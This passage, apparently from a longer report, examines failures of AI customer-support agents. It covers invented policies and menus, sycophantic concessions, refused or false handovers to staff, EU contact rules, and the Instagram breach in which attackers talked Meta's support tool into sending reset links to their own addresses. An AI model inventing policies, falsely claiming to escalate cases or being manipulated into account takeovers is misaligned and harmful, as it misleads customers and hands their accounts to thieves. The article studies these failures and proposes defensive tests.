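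ZDNET disclosed that its parent company, Ziff Davis, had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement earlier that year, so a reader might reasonably want more evidence than the publication's screenshot. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Ray that the company had no dedicated place for consumers to report bugs in the app.

When Ray tested the agent again, it told him at the start that he could not report a bug in the app, and asked for a description that it could forward to the developers. Ray counted this as progress. The agent no longer mentioned the false menu, but its offer to forward his description was a new claim about what OpenAI's support could do. If it had no tool for forwarding reports, it had replaced one invented feature with another. A tester could check by asking for a case number and then asking a human employee to find the case.

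Users have at least one public place to report bugs. *The ChatGPT bug fixing sprint*, a thread by vb on OpenAI's community forum, invites people to post every ChatGPT bug they can reproduce. This thread is not the menu that the agent described. OpenAI could add that menu at any time, so anyone who repeats Ray's test should check the current app before counting the same advice as an invention.

It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot invented a claim or accurately repeated incomplete records. In *ChatGPT app stuck on logo screen on iPadOS 17*, a different complaint about the iPad app, a customer whose app would not load wrote to support and received what he took to be an AI reply, saying there was no known issue. Several others in the thread had the same fault. But if OpenAI's records did not yet list the problem, the reply reported those records correctly, and the failure was that user complaints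 were too slow to reach them.

### Why support agents invent answers

Cursor and OpenAI have not published the internal records of these conversations, so any account of the cause is partly inference. The failure probably began with the search. Ray wanted to know how to report a bug, but OpenAI had no procedure for that, so no help article could describe one. A search engine still returns the closest articles, perhaps ones on how to report a harmful chat or where to find the account menu.

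The language model then writes a likely continuation. It was trained on many manuals and support pages, and a large share of those tell users to open a help menu and choose something like "Report a problem". This advice would probably be correct for an ordinary app. Device limits are just as common among paid subscriptions, and companies usually justify them on security grounds. Both invented answers were therefore good guesses about a typical product but wrong about the actual one.

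The same pattern also occurs outside customer support. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, describes how his sheet-music site, Soundslice, began receiving screenshots of ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain typed characters. ChatGPT had been telling people that Soundslice could play it. The site had never supported the format, though a music site plausibly might. As the title indicates, the company then added the feature, which would have made ChatGPT's statement true.

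Finally, no one compares the reply with the product before it goes out. Even an agent that checks its drafts normally compares them only with other text, such as the help articles, and doesn't open the app on an iPad to see whether a menu exists. This check can catch a reply that contradicts an article, but it may miss an invented menu that no article mentions.

Giving a chatbot partly relevant articles may lead to more wrong answers than giving it none. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) tested language models on general-knowledge questions with and without retrieved passages. Gemma, a small open model from Google, answered 10% of questions incorrectly with no passages, when it mostly declined to answer, and 66% incorrectly when the passages did not contain enough information to answer them. The paper suggests that extra text makes a model more confident even when it doesn't help.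 Those models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but a support chatbot faces this situation whenever a customer asks about something the help centre only partly covers.

### What a concession is worth

OpenAI's agent admitted the error as soon as Ray objected, but the admission does not show that it had the correct information all along. Ray had just told it that the option did not exist, and developers train chatbots to be cooperative, which makes them likely to agree with a complaint. The agent's remark about reporting individual chats was accurate and may have come from real information about the app. The correction had no effect beyond that conversation, and the email reply repeated the mistake.

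Chatbots don't always back down when they are wrong. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter "e" in a word and then defended its count when the user objected. The video involved the general chatbot, not a support agent, but it shows that a chatbot's insistence, like its apologies, is not a reliable sign of whether its answer was correct.

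A tester should also challenge answers she knows are correct, to see whether the agent concedes only when it is wrong. Ray could have asked how to flag a violent reply, waited for the agent to describe the "Report" command, and then written, "I can't find that." A good agent would say more exactly where to look, or ask which version of the app he had. If it apologised and agreed that the command did not exist, its earlier apology would be very weak evidence that it had made a mistake.

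Numbers make the comparison clearer. Suppose that a tester challenges 20 wrong answers and the agent concedes 18 times, or 90%. She then challenges 20 correct answers in the same words, each in a fresh session, and it concedes 16 times, or 80%. Now the agent gives her an answer she can't check, and she thinks it equally likely to be right or wrong. She challenges it and it concedes. The probability that the answer was wrong rises only from 50% to

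0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

If the agent had conceded on only two of the 20 correct answers, the same concession would raise the probability to 90%. Rates from 20 attempts are rough. The challenge should also contain no new facts. "Are you sure?" tests whether the agent can find its own mistake, while "That menu doesn't exist" mainly tests whether it accepts what a customer tells it.

### Sources, permission to abstain, and labels

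Companies can require each answer to be based on a passage from their own documents. This makes it harder for a model to fall back on what similar products do, but as the results for Gemma indicate, the passage must answer the question. Joren and colleagues also estimated whether the passages were sufficient, and used that estimate together with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers the models still gave, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10%, a useful but modest gain.

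A link to the source also lets the customer check the answer. Linking works best for policies the company has written down. Cursor had no page to link to, so a strict agent would have had to say that it could find no published rule on devices.

Models can learn to give that kind of reply. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual tests reward guessing, because a lucky guess scores a point and "I don't know" scores nothing. It compares two of the company's models on short factual questions:

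| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one and almost as many right ones. The two models also differ in other ways. The questions were deliberately hard trivia, so a support agent with a decent help centre should need to decline far less often. But it faces a similar trade-off. If it admits that it doesn't know the answer, the customer's problem remains unsolved and the operator must pay someone else to solve it. A company that judges its agent by the share of conversations it finishes alone therefore has a reason to prefer that it guess.

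A label saying that an AI wrote the email would have given BrokenToasterOven reason to be suspicious, and perhaps to ask for a person before telling Reddit that the company had changed its terms. It would not have made Sam's answer more accurate. According to Goldman, Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, partly blamed the uproar on Cursor's failure to disclose that Sam was a bot.

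Mathew Patterson, writing for Help Scout, which sells support software with AI features, considers Cursor's labels the most obvious first step. He also points out that customers can't see the company's internal records, so they can't verify what support tells them. A customer who knows from the label that an AI wrote the reply therefore still doesn't know whether the one-device rule exists. Patterson also notes that Truell's phrase for Cursor's system, "AI-assisted responses", left unclear whether a person had been involved.

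Labelling AI replies helps less once customers stop believing that people write the unlabelled ones. In an undated thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, one customer lists emails from "Sam AI" and "Billing Jessica" and describes them all as automated or heavily templated. Another says that a "Billing Support Executive" refused a refund by citing a clause that was not in the terms of service, and assumes this was also a bot. If the clause was missing, this would be another invented policy, one that cost the customer money. But the thread contains only the customers' side, and a human employee can misquote the terms too.

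### Liability for what a chatbot states

The leading case on who is liable for such errors is still *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly promised Jake Moffatt a bereavement refund. By Fisher's figures, he paid more than $1,600 for flights that would have cost about $760 at the reduced fare. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

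Moffatt was awarded C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that he had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that the chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should double-check one part of a company's website against another. A company that relies on source links may therefore still be liable for a wrong answer next to a correct link.

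Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on it. The conversation took place in November 2022, before companies commonly used large language models for support, so the case is weak evidence about how today's agents fail. The decision does not bind other courts, but the law firm Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* advises companies that their chatbots' statements will most likely bind them, accurate or not, and that they need formal procedures for when a chatbot contradicts official policy.

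US law was still unsettled in 2026 on whether a chatbot's promises bind the business that uses it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from Syracuse University, urged courts not to wait for new statutes on AI. It relies on apparent authority, the doctrine that a business is bound when it leads outsiders reasonably to believe that someone may act for it. The article cites a February 2026 Reddit post, not a ruling, in which a British shop owner sought legal advice after a chat assistant made up an 80% discount and a customer used it for an order of more than £8,000. The doctrine also gives the shop a possible defense, because a customer who had coaxed the discount out of the assistant, as Chris Bakke did with the $1 Chevrolet, could hardly claim to have reasonably believed it was genuine.

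These principles better protect customers who can prove a financial loss. Moffatt could prove one because he had bought tickets relying on a benefit that did not exist. Someone who cancelled Cursor over an invented restriction, or spent an evening looking for a nonexistent menu, would find it much harder to show a loss worth claiming.

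## When a support agent should hand over to a person

An agent that finds no published rule on device limits should tell the customer so, but this helps her only if the agent can then escalate the case to somebody with the power to decide it. If a customer disputes an invoice, transferring her to an employee who can read it but can neither refund the charge nor find out what caused it only adds a delay.

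In the earlier example, a subscriber wants a refund after upgrading mid-month. The agent should hand her over to a person if it cannot read her invoices, if the refund rule doesn't cover upgrades, or if she is owed more than the agent may pay out. It should also hand her over once she has explained the problem twice and received much the same answer both times, because a third attempt will probably go no better.

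### Four ways a handover can fail

In a missed handover, the agent doesn't recognise that a case needs a person and keeps answering. In a refused handover, the agent rejects or ignores a customer's request for a person, although the company's rules allow the handover. In a false handover, the agent says it has passed the case on when it hasn't. In an unanswered handover, the case reaches the staff's queue, but nobody deals with it.

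| Failure | What the customer sees | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed handover | More answers that don't solve the problem | A better model or better guidelines for escalating |
| Refused handover | A refusal, or another answer in place of a transfer | Correct instructions and a working transfer tool |
| False handover | A promise, then silence | A check that the transfer worked before the agent announces it |
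| Unanswered handover | A promise, then silence | More staff, or fewer cases |

Missed, refused and false handovers are faults of the agent, if "agent" includes the instructions and tools that the company has given the model. An unanswered handover is a staffing problem that even a perfect model would not fix.

An agent that misses fewer handovers could even lengthen the wait for a person. Suppose a company's staff can close 900 escalated cases a day and 1,000 arrive. The backlog grows by 100 a day, so after 90 days it holds 9,000 cases, and a new customer waits ten days. If engineers then fix the missed handovers and the agent passes on 1,100 cases a day, the backlog grows twice as fast. A company that is short of staff therefore has a reason not to search thoroughly for missed handovers.

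A high average accuracy can also hide missed handovers. Fin's vendor reports that its escalation model is over 98% accurate. Suppose that 5% of conversations need a person, or 500 in every 10,000. An agent that never escalated would then be right 95% of the time. One that was exactly 98% accurate would make 200 wrong decisions, and if all were missed handovers, 40% of the customers who needed a person would not get one. The real errors are presumably a mix of missed and unnecessary handovers, but we can't work out the proportions from the accuracy figure alone.

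### Nick Vecchioni's month of silence

Between 3 and 5 March 2026, Anthropic sent Nick Vecchioni, a subscriber to its Claude Max plan for individuals, 16 invoices of $10 to $13 each, about $180 in all. They were for "Extra Usage", which Anthropic bills on top of a subscription. In *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond*, Vecchioni writes that he was away from his laptop at the time, sailing with his parents. His dashboard showed a session at 100% of its limit, but his history in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed only two tiny sessions on 5 March and none on the two days before.

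On 7 March Vecchioni emailed this evidence to Anthropic's support address. Fin replied within two minutes and sent him to the refund request form in the app. He says that form covers subscriptions but not Extra Usage, which fits the instructions in Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*. He also wanted somebody to explain what had gone wrong, which the form couldn't provide.

He wrote back asking for a human and was told that a member of the team would be with him "as soon as we can". He followed up on 17 March, on 25 March and on 8 April, when he published his account. By then he had waited 32 days.

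Fin's first reply was a missed handover. Vecchioni had described charges without any matching use, and only someone with access to Anthropic's billing records could investigate those. Fin may have offered a refund form because that is probably the right answer to most billing complaints. The reply to his second message did not refuse him a person, but it led to either a false handover or an unanswered one, and an outsider can't tell which. The reply's wording resembles the acknowledgement that help-desk software sends when it opens a ticket, so an unanswered handover seems more likely. Anthropic could find out by checking whether his case was ever in a human queue.

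Vecchioni's account stops on 8 April with the case still open. At the end of April, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as trq_, promised a full refund and credits worth a month's subscription to everyone affected by what appears to be a different fault. Some customers' programming projects mentioned a file called HERMES.md in their history, and Anthropic's software treated this as a sign that the customers were using another company's tool and billed them outside their plan. Vecchioni had reported charges for days on which he had no sessions, so the promise doesn't show that he got his money back.

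Thariq also wrote that support was poor in the HERMES.md affair because the company's support flow "wasn't set up to route a complex bug like this to engineering". More support staff alone would not solve this problem, because they would still have nobody to send a software fault to. According to a customer in the same discussion, Anthropic's support had said before the promise of refunds that it was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors". Several commenters thought an AI had written this reply. Whoever wrote it, the company could pay and later promised to, so the customer had needed a person with authority over the refund rule.

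Other Anthropic customers described related failures that spring. One, the Hacker News user areoform, reported a $200 charge for a gift subscription sent to an email address that didn't work, and said that the bot passed the case to staff, who closed it without comment. They also quoted the agent's message, which promised that the team would follow up "shortly". If staff did close the ticket, the handover worked but staff mishandled the case. However, help-desk software can also close tickets automatically, which would look the same to the customer.

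In April 2026 a thief used a leaked API key, the password that lets software use Claude, to run up about $650 on a small software developer's account. AGENCE CRAZYCOM, in *[API Billing] Key leak + $650 third-party Opus usage Fin can't escalate* recounts seven exchanges with the support chatbot, Fin, which finally said it could not escalate to a human and had no access to the assignment queue. The developer admitted the leak and asked only for a goodwill credit. Fin's account of its tools may have been accurate, but the developer had a ticket number, so the case may already have been waiting for a person.

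### Vladimir Iglovikov's four replies from OpenAI

Vladimir Iglovikov maintains Albumentations, an open-source library for altering images. In early March 2026 he applied to OpenAI's Codex Open Source Fund, which advertised grants of up to $25,000 in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models). After a month without news, he asked a friend at OpenAI to inquire. In mid-April he received an email that began "You're in" and offered six months of ChatGPT Pro. When he clicked the button to activate it, he got the message that the promotion was not available for his plan.

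In *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*, Iglovikov reproduces the emails that followed. All four of OpenAI's emails are signed "Mayumi". In the first, OpenAI told him that the only active promotions for Codex, its programming agent, were for business users and students, and advised him to watch for future offers. Iglovikov replied that he had applied to the open-source fund and asked whether OpenAI had approved his account for it.

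The second email conceded that the fund was separate from the standard promotions, but then described the programme in general terms, saying that benefits vary, depend on eligibility and may expire. Iglovikov narrowed his question to whether OpenAI had approved his application, yes or no, and if so, what it had approved and where he could see it. He asked Mayumi to check the application's internal status and not to describe the programme again.

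Support sent Iglovikov four possible reasons why a benefit might not appear, guessed that his application had most likely not produced one, and told him he didn't need to do anything further. He replied by quoting the approval email word for word. He asked whether OpenAI had sent it in error and whether it had added the six months of Pro to his account. If support could not check, he asked it to escalate the case to the team that could.

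The fourth email said that such a message does not always guarantee the benefit. It said Iglovikov's ChatGPT Plus subscription might be blocking the offer and suggested that he try again without it. It did not address the request to escalate. The case was unresolved when he published the thread.

Iglovikov's yes-or-no questions were good tests, although he asked them because he wanted the answers. Each had a definite answer in OpenAI's records that no general description of the fund could supply. In its four emails, support never said that it had looked for those answers or that it was unable to look. The suggestion about Plus, which the first email had already hinted at, may well have been correct. But support said only "may", and Iglovikov would have had to give up a paid subscription to find out.

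If an AI wrote the emails, it should have handed over to a person by the second reply at the latest, and it refused to do so in the fourth. Iglovikov is certain that an AI wrote them. He relies on a sentence in the third email that begins, "Since this is automatically reviewed by our system", which he takes as a disclosure that the support channel is automated. But the rest of the sentence, like the rest of the email, is about whether his application had led to a benefit, so "this" most naturally means the application. A human employee could have written the same words about a grant programme that screens applicants by computer.

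The other clues are mixed. OpenAI uses AI agents for email support, so an AI is the more likely author even without the evidence in the thread. The repeated opening thanks and the lists of possibilities fit that, but they also fit an employee pasting prepared paragraphs. The second email arrived about seven hours after Iglovikov's message, which is slow for a machine, though a company can hold automated replies in a queue. The fourth email mentions that he is on ChatGPT Plus, which he had not said in the thread, so its author had either seen some of his account data or guessed from the error message he described. A person or an AI agent could have done either.

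An AI probably drafted the emails, but the thread doesn't prove it, and a person may have approved them. The same doubt applies to *Support Chat is beyond useless*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum. The user who posted it was occasionally passed to a "real" person, but concluded that this was another bot because the answers were nearly identical to the chatbot's. Staff who work from the same help articles would also give nearly identical answers.

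Iglovikov also claims that OpenAI's support model is two generations behind the ones it sells. The emails aren't enough to establish this, because the agent may have had no access to the fund's records. It should have been able to say so, and his criticism on that point is fair.

### Who may reach a person at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes rules on which customers may reach its staff if Fin can't help them. The Console in the table is the website where developers manage their use of the Claude API.

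| Customer | Support available |
|---|---|
| Subscriber to Pro, Max or Ultra | Fin, then the human support team |
| Owner of a Team or Enterprise plan; Console admin | Fin, then the human support team |
| Enterprise member whom an owner has named as a support contact | Fin, with the option to wait for a person |
| Any other member of a Team, Enterprise or Console organisation | Fin only; an owner, admin or support contact can write on the member's behalf |
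| Free user | Fin, plus help with deleting an account if the user can't do it alone |

These rules are narrower than they used to be. In July 2025 Anthropic listed help from its support team as a benefit for paid users, including users of Team and Enterprise plans and the API Console. Now most employees of a company that pays for Claude have to go through a colleague to reach that team. An Enterprise owner can also switch support contacts off, and then nobody in the organisation is routed to a human, according to Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support*.

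Customers who qualify for human support from Anthropic receive it in writing, since the company offers no phone or live chat support. Anthropic doesn't publish response times, but says they vary with the customer's plan and the severity of the problem. It asks customers to keep each problem in one conversation, because staff must sort duplicates again. Customers who have heard nothing can follow up by replying in the existing conversation, which puts it back in the queue.

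As a Max subscriber, Vecchioni was entitled to human support, so the tiers do not explain why he heard nothing for a month. The developer whose key was stolen was probably entitled to it too, since the owner of a very small firm's account is usually also its Console admin. If so, Fin's statement that it could not escalate contradicted the rules.

Anthropic is testing a portal that shows an organisation all its open and closed support cases. A customer could use this list to tell a false handover from an unanswered one, since a case that never reached the staff would presumably be missing. During the test, only Console admins and Enterprise owners on teams chosen by Anthropic can use the portal, so an individual subscriber in Vecchioni's position could not use it to check whether a case had reached the staff.

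### When the agent is right and the customer is stuck

Suppose a designer uses Claude on her employer's Team plan, and a shared project disappears. Fin finds no relevant help article and tells her that the plan's owner can contact the support team. But the owner has left the firm and no longer answers email. The designer asks for a person, and Fin repeats that it cannot transfer her.

Fin has followed the rule exactly, so a benchmark that scores an agent against its operator's written policy would give it full marks. The designer would give it none. She has reached a dead end, although none of the four failures occurred. This wasn't a refused handover in the sense used here, because the rules didn't allow one.

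The agent shouldn't break the rule for her, because it has only her word about the missing owner. If a sad story were enough to get past Fin, people would soon learn to tell one, and some of them would be trying to get at a project that isn't theirs. The company should decide whether to make an exception, and it can write one into the rule, perhaps for members whose owner hasn't logged in for 60 days. Until it does, the agent can only tell her plainly that it can't transfer her and give her a summary of the case to send to whoever now runs the firm's account.

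The rules can also deny a person's help to someone who has done nothing unusual. Suppose Anthropic's payment system wrongly rejects a subscriber's card and moves her to the free plan. She needs a person to correct the mistake, but the support tiers, read literally, give free users only Fin, so the mistake has removed her right to report it to anyone who could fix it. Anthropic promises subscription help to paying customers who can't log in, but she can log in. A sensible rule would base her access to support on what she was paying for when the problem began.

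A tester who is refused a handover to a person should look up the published rule before classifying the refusal. If the rule entitles her to speak to a person, the agent or its configuration is at fault. If it doesn't, her complaint is with the company's policy, and a better model would also refuse her.

### How much human help a company owes

The companies' best argument is volume. Suppose that ten million people use a product and 1% of them write to support each month. At ten minutes each, those 100,000 conversations take about 16,700 hours, or the full-time work of about 110 people. If most of the questions have an answer in the help centre, an agent that replies in two minutes serves those customers better than an employee who replies days later. It also leaves employees more time for the remaining cases.

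If every request for a person succeeded, many customers would ask for one in their first message, and the queue would fill with requests about forgotten passwords. Companies also have to consider abuse, since one person can open many free accounts and send a complaint from each. A thief can also try to talk an employee into a refund or a password reset. For business plans, sending members through an owner also helps because the owner knows who works at the company.

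These arguments justify having an agent answer first, but they are much weaker reasons for giving a paying customer no person to contact afterwards. Customers who still need a person after talking to a competent agent are more likely to have unusual problems, including ones the company caused. No help article covers a billing fault the company hasn't discovered yet. If the agent turns away the first fifty people who report it, the company also loses its earliest warning, and the HERMES.md affair suggests this can happen at Anthropic.

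Customers are also poorly placed to solve these problems themselves. Anthropic had both Vecchioni's money and the records that would show why it had charged him. Half an hour of an employee's time would have cost much less than $180. Vecchioni objected to support that was only AI and that kept customers from the people who could help, though he accepted AI as part of support. Calling may not get a customer to a person either, since an AI agent now answers OpenAI's English-language phone line.

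On this evidence, the case for rationing human support is good for free users with ordinary questions but poor for anyone disputing a charge. A company could promise a reply from a person within a stated number of days whenever money is at stake, without hiring 110 people. Customers could then judge the company by whether it met that deadline.

### What European law requires

European Union law limits companies' freedom to decide when a support agent should hand over to a person. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers "intermediary services", broadly those that transmit or store information for their users. Article 12, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires every provider of such a service to name a single point of contact. Users must be able to communicate with the provider through it "directly and rapidly", by electronic means and in a user-friendly way, and to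 choose the means of communication, "which shall not solely rely on automated tools". Providers must also publish the information that users need to find the contact point.

In its transparency report under the Act, Anthropic accepts that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Online Safety Contacts* gave users in the EU an email address. A month later, its *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* offered the support chat or the email address. The current version lists only the chat, which Anthropic describes as its single point of contact for these users. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* also gives an "AI chat interface" in the help centre as the contact point. Inflection AI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2025) offers users of its chatbot Pi both a function in the app and an email address.

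A company does not break the rule just by naming a chat that begins with an AI, because the word "solely" leaves room for automation. But users must be able to get from the chat to a person. In principle, a paying Anthropic subscriber can, and can continue the conversation by email, which gives some choice of means. If Anthropic applies its ordinary support tiers to its European contact point, though, a free user in Paris can reach only Fin about nearly everything, and it is hard to see how that satisfies Article 12. Anthropic may treat European inquiries differently in practice, but its page for EU users refers them to the general support instructions.

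An email address would not by itself satisfy the article either, because the article excludes any means of contact that relies on automation alone, whether by chat or email. When Cursor's customers emailed support, an AI agent called Sam replied.

Article 12 also doesn't guarantee that a customer's problem will be solved. It sets no deadline beyond the word "rapidly", and it doesn't require the person who answers to be able to grant a refund. A European customer who had waited 32 days, as Vecchioni did, could reasonably argue that this was not rapid, but a customer in California could not use that argument because the Act protects only users in the EU.

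## Support agents that can change accounts

A support agent that can issue refunds or reset passwords itself can spare many customers the wait for a person, but its mistakes are more dangerous. When the chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1, nobody got the car, because the chatbot could only write text. A customer who gets an invented answer may still check it before acting on it, but a wrong action takes effect at once and may harm someone who never contacted support. In the spring of 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI-assisted support tool at Meta for password resets.

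### How an authorisation check works

An authorisation check runs in ordinary software immediately before the action, and blocks it if the person asking has no right to it.

The subscriber who wants a refund for her upgrade charge is logged in, so the company's server holds a session that ties her browser to her account. The model reads her message and requests a refund of a particular invoice. The code looks up which account the invoice belongs to, compares it with the account in the session, and applies the refund rule to the amount. If the model requests a refund of someone else's invoice, whether by mistake or because she manipulated it, the code rejects the request, since nothing she types can change which account the invoice belongs to.

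This check works only if the facts come from a source the customer can't influence. If the model takes both the invoice number and the account number from the conversation, the code compares two numbers that the customer provided, and a thief who knows both will pass.

The check has to work whatever the customer says, because a model's output depends on all the text it receives, and the customer writes part of that text. Developers can train a model to resist manipulation most of the time, but they can't guarantee that it will resist every message. A cautious company therefore assumes that a determined customer can get the model to request anything its tools allow, and asks what would happen if the customer could call those tools directly. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) likewise argues that, in Meta's tool, something outside the model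 must establish the user's identity before any action runs.

The weakness is much older than language models. Security researchers call it the "confused deputy" problem, in which a user tricks a program into using powers that the user lacks. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* applies the term to the Instagram case.

A locked-out customer has no logged-in session, so the company has to rely on something it recorded earlier, such as an email address. The safest password-reset function would accept no address from the model and always write to the one on file. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog post *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) proposed this rule and added that the model should never handle the reset codes.

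The rule shuts out honest owners who have lost access to their old mailbox, and they are the kind of people who write to support. They need another way to prove who they are. By December 2025, Meta had improved its recognition of users' familiar devices and added an optional selfie video to its recovery methods. A familiar device or a selfie video could justify sending a link to a new address, but a claim made in chat is not enough alone.

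### The Instagram account-recovery breach

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, describes the failure of High Touch Support, a tool that helped people who were locked out of Instagram. They could ask it to send a password-reset link to their email address. The software should have rejected any address that didn't match the one on the account, but it sent links to addresses that had no connection with the accounts. Whoever received a link could set a new password.

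Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, protected many owners at the next step. According to Meta, an intruder with the new password could log in only if the owner had not turned this on. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers who published a video of the method also said it failed against protected accounts. An early article, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), described the attackers as completing two-factor authentication. This is probably wrong, because Meta and the hackers described the same limit even though Meta had a reason to play down the flaw and the hackers had a reason to boast about it.

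Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. It lists 20,225 people as affected, 30 of them in Maine. Meta explained in the Nebraska letter that it counted users whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta called this number an upper bound because the person who entered might in some cases have been the real owner. It evidently could not always tell from its records whether that person was a thief or an owner who had given a new address.

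Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, reported a larger figure from internal documents. According to the documents, the flaw affected roughly 34,000 accounts, hackers breached 20,000 of them, and over 3,500 had their usernames taken and changed. The documents as reported don't explain the gap between the two totals, but both could be right if the attackers reset the passwords of the other 14,000 or so accounts and then couldn't log in. If so, two-factor authentication stopped about 40% of the attempted takeovers.

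ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats all 20,225 users in the Maine filing as Americans. The filing doesn't say they were, and the state figures make it unlikely. Meta reported 67 affected users in Maine and Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population. If the American victims were spread evenly across the country, there would be about 6,700 of them, a third of the total. This estimate is crude because thieves choose their targets, but many of the victims were probably abroad.

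The harm to each owner varied. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, said it took five to ten minutes to get her account back. Owners can't so easily undo a stranger reading their private messages, and Meta told Nebraska it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had seen. Many thieves wanted the usernames themselves. Short Instagram usernames sell for thousands of dollars, and the hackers offered stolen ones on Telegram, a messaging service. The most famous victim, the Obama White House account, may not have been part of this breach. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta confirmed that somebody had hacked the account but disputed that they had used this method.

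### Did the model fail, or the software around it?

Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Isaac and Tan that internal back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Security specialists described the breach differently. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared it in Krebs on Security to social engineering, in which a criminal talks an employee into granting access. He considers chatbots as eager to help as employees and as easy to trick. Experts told Reuters that the attack was a prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model overrides what its operator wanted. Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift blamed the design, telling Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions "without privileged access controls".

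Meta is right that the missing check lay outside the model, and its absence was enough to cause the breach. If Meta had offered a plain web form with boxes for a username and an email address, connected to the same faulty code, a thief could have filled it in and received the link. Even a model that was easy to manipulate could not have sent a link to the wrong address if the code had compared the addresses.

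A more cautious model would have helped only a little, because an owner and a thief can send the same request in the same words, and a model that sees only those words can't tell them apart. Even a model that refused nearly every attempt would eventually have accepted a request from a thief who kept trying. The model might have done better if it could see the address on file and had instructions to compare it with the new one. It is not publicly known whether Meta gave it such instructions, but if so, the model also failed.

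Meta's defence is much weaker when applied to the whole agent rather than just the model. The agent includes its functions and permissions as well as its model, and the person who lost her account did not deal with any one part separately. Meta told Nebraska that the flaw was a vulnerability in an account-recovery support tool, then wrote a few lines later that the tool had worked properly. Both statements can be true only if "tool" means the whole system in the first and the conversational part in the second.

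The chat may also have made the missing check easier to exploit. A conventional reset page usually asks for a username and then emails the address on file, with no field for entering a different one. In a chat, customers can type any request, and the model uses what they write to fill in the function's inputs. Engineers who connect an old function to a model may therefore give customers access to options they could not reach before. Meta has not published enough about its code to show whether this happened at Instagram.

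Schneier is more pessimistic. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others, that no company can block them as a class, and that chatbots built on language models aren't trustworthy enough for this job. He is right about attempts to persuade the model, but an authorisation check doesn't have to recognise the tactic, because it only compares the address with the record. His objection is stronger when no record can settle the matter. If a customer has lost her mailbox, phone and old device, somebody has to judge whether her story and documents are convincing, and a company would be unwise to leave that to a model that strangers can practise deceiving.

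People also make such judgements badly at times. The Next Web assumes that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity, but it also reports that thieves used to steal usernames by bribing staff at phone companies. A bribed employee can hand over only the accounts they can reach before someone notices. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out that an automated system repeats the same mistake at any hour for anyone who discovers it.

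An in-house AI agent at Meta had already caused a critical security incident in March 2026 by exposing sensitive user data to unauthorised people, according to a report by The Information that Tangermann summarises. That agent did not serve customers, so the case is only loosely comparable, but it shows that an agent can expose private data even when no outsider tries to trick it.

### Tests that could have found the missing check

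The two explanations lead to different tests. Someone who thinks the attackers tricked the model will send it trickier messages and count its refusals, while someone who thinks the code lacked a check will make an ordinary request with the wrong address and see where the link is sent.

A test that checked only the conversation could easily have missed the fault. In the transcript, a locked-out customer asks for a reset link and the agent politely sends one, as Meta built the tool to do. A reader would have to know which address was on the account to see anything wrong.

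| Test | What the tester looks at | Would it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conversation | Tone, accuracy, obedience to policy | Probably not |
| Run the conversation with imitation tools | The details the model puts in its request | Only if the scoring compares the two addresses |
| Run it with the real software, on test accounts | Which mailbox receives the link | Yes |
| Call the reset function directly, without the model | Whether the code rejects a wrong address | Yes, on each route tested |

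Imitation tools, which many benchmarks use, are a particular problem here because they can't show whether Meta's engineers included the address check. The tester writes a small program that stands in for the company's systems and replies "link sent". If she builds the check into her program, the test passes in an environment safer than the real one.

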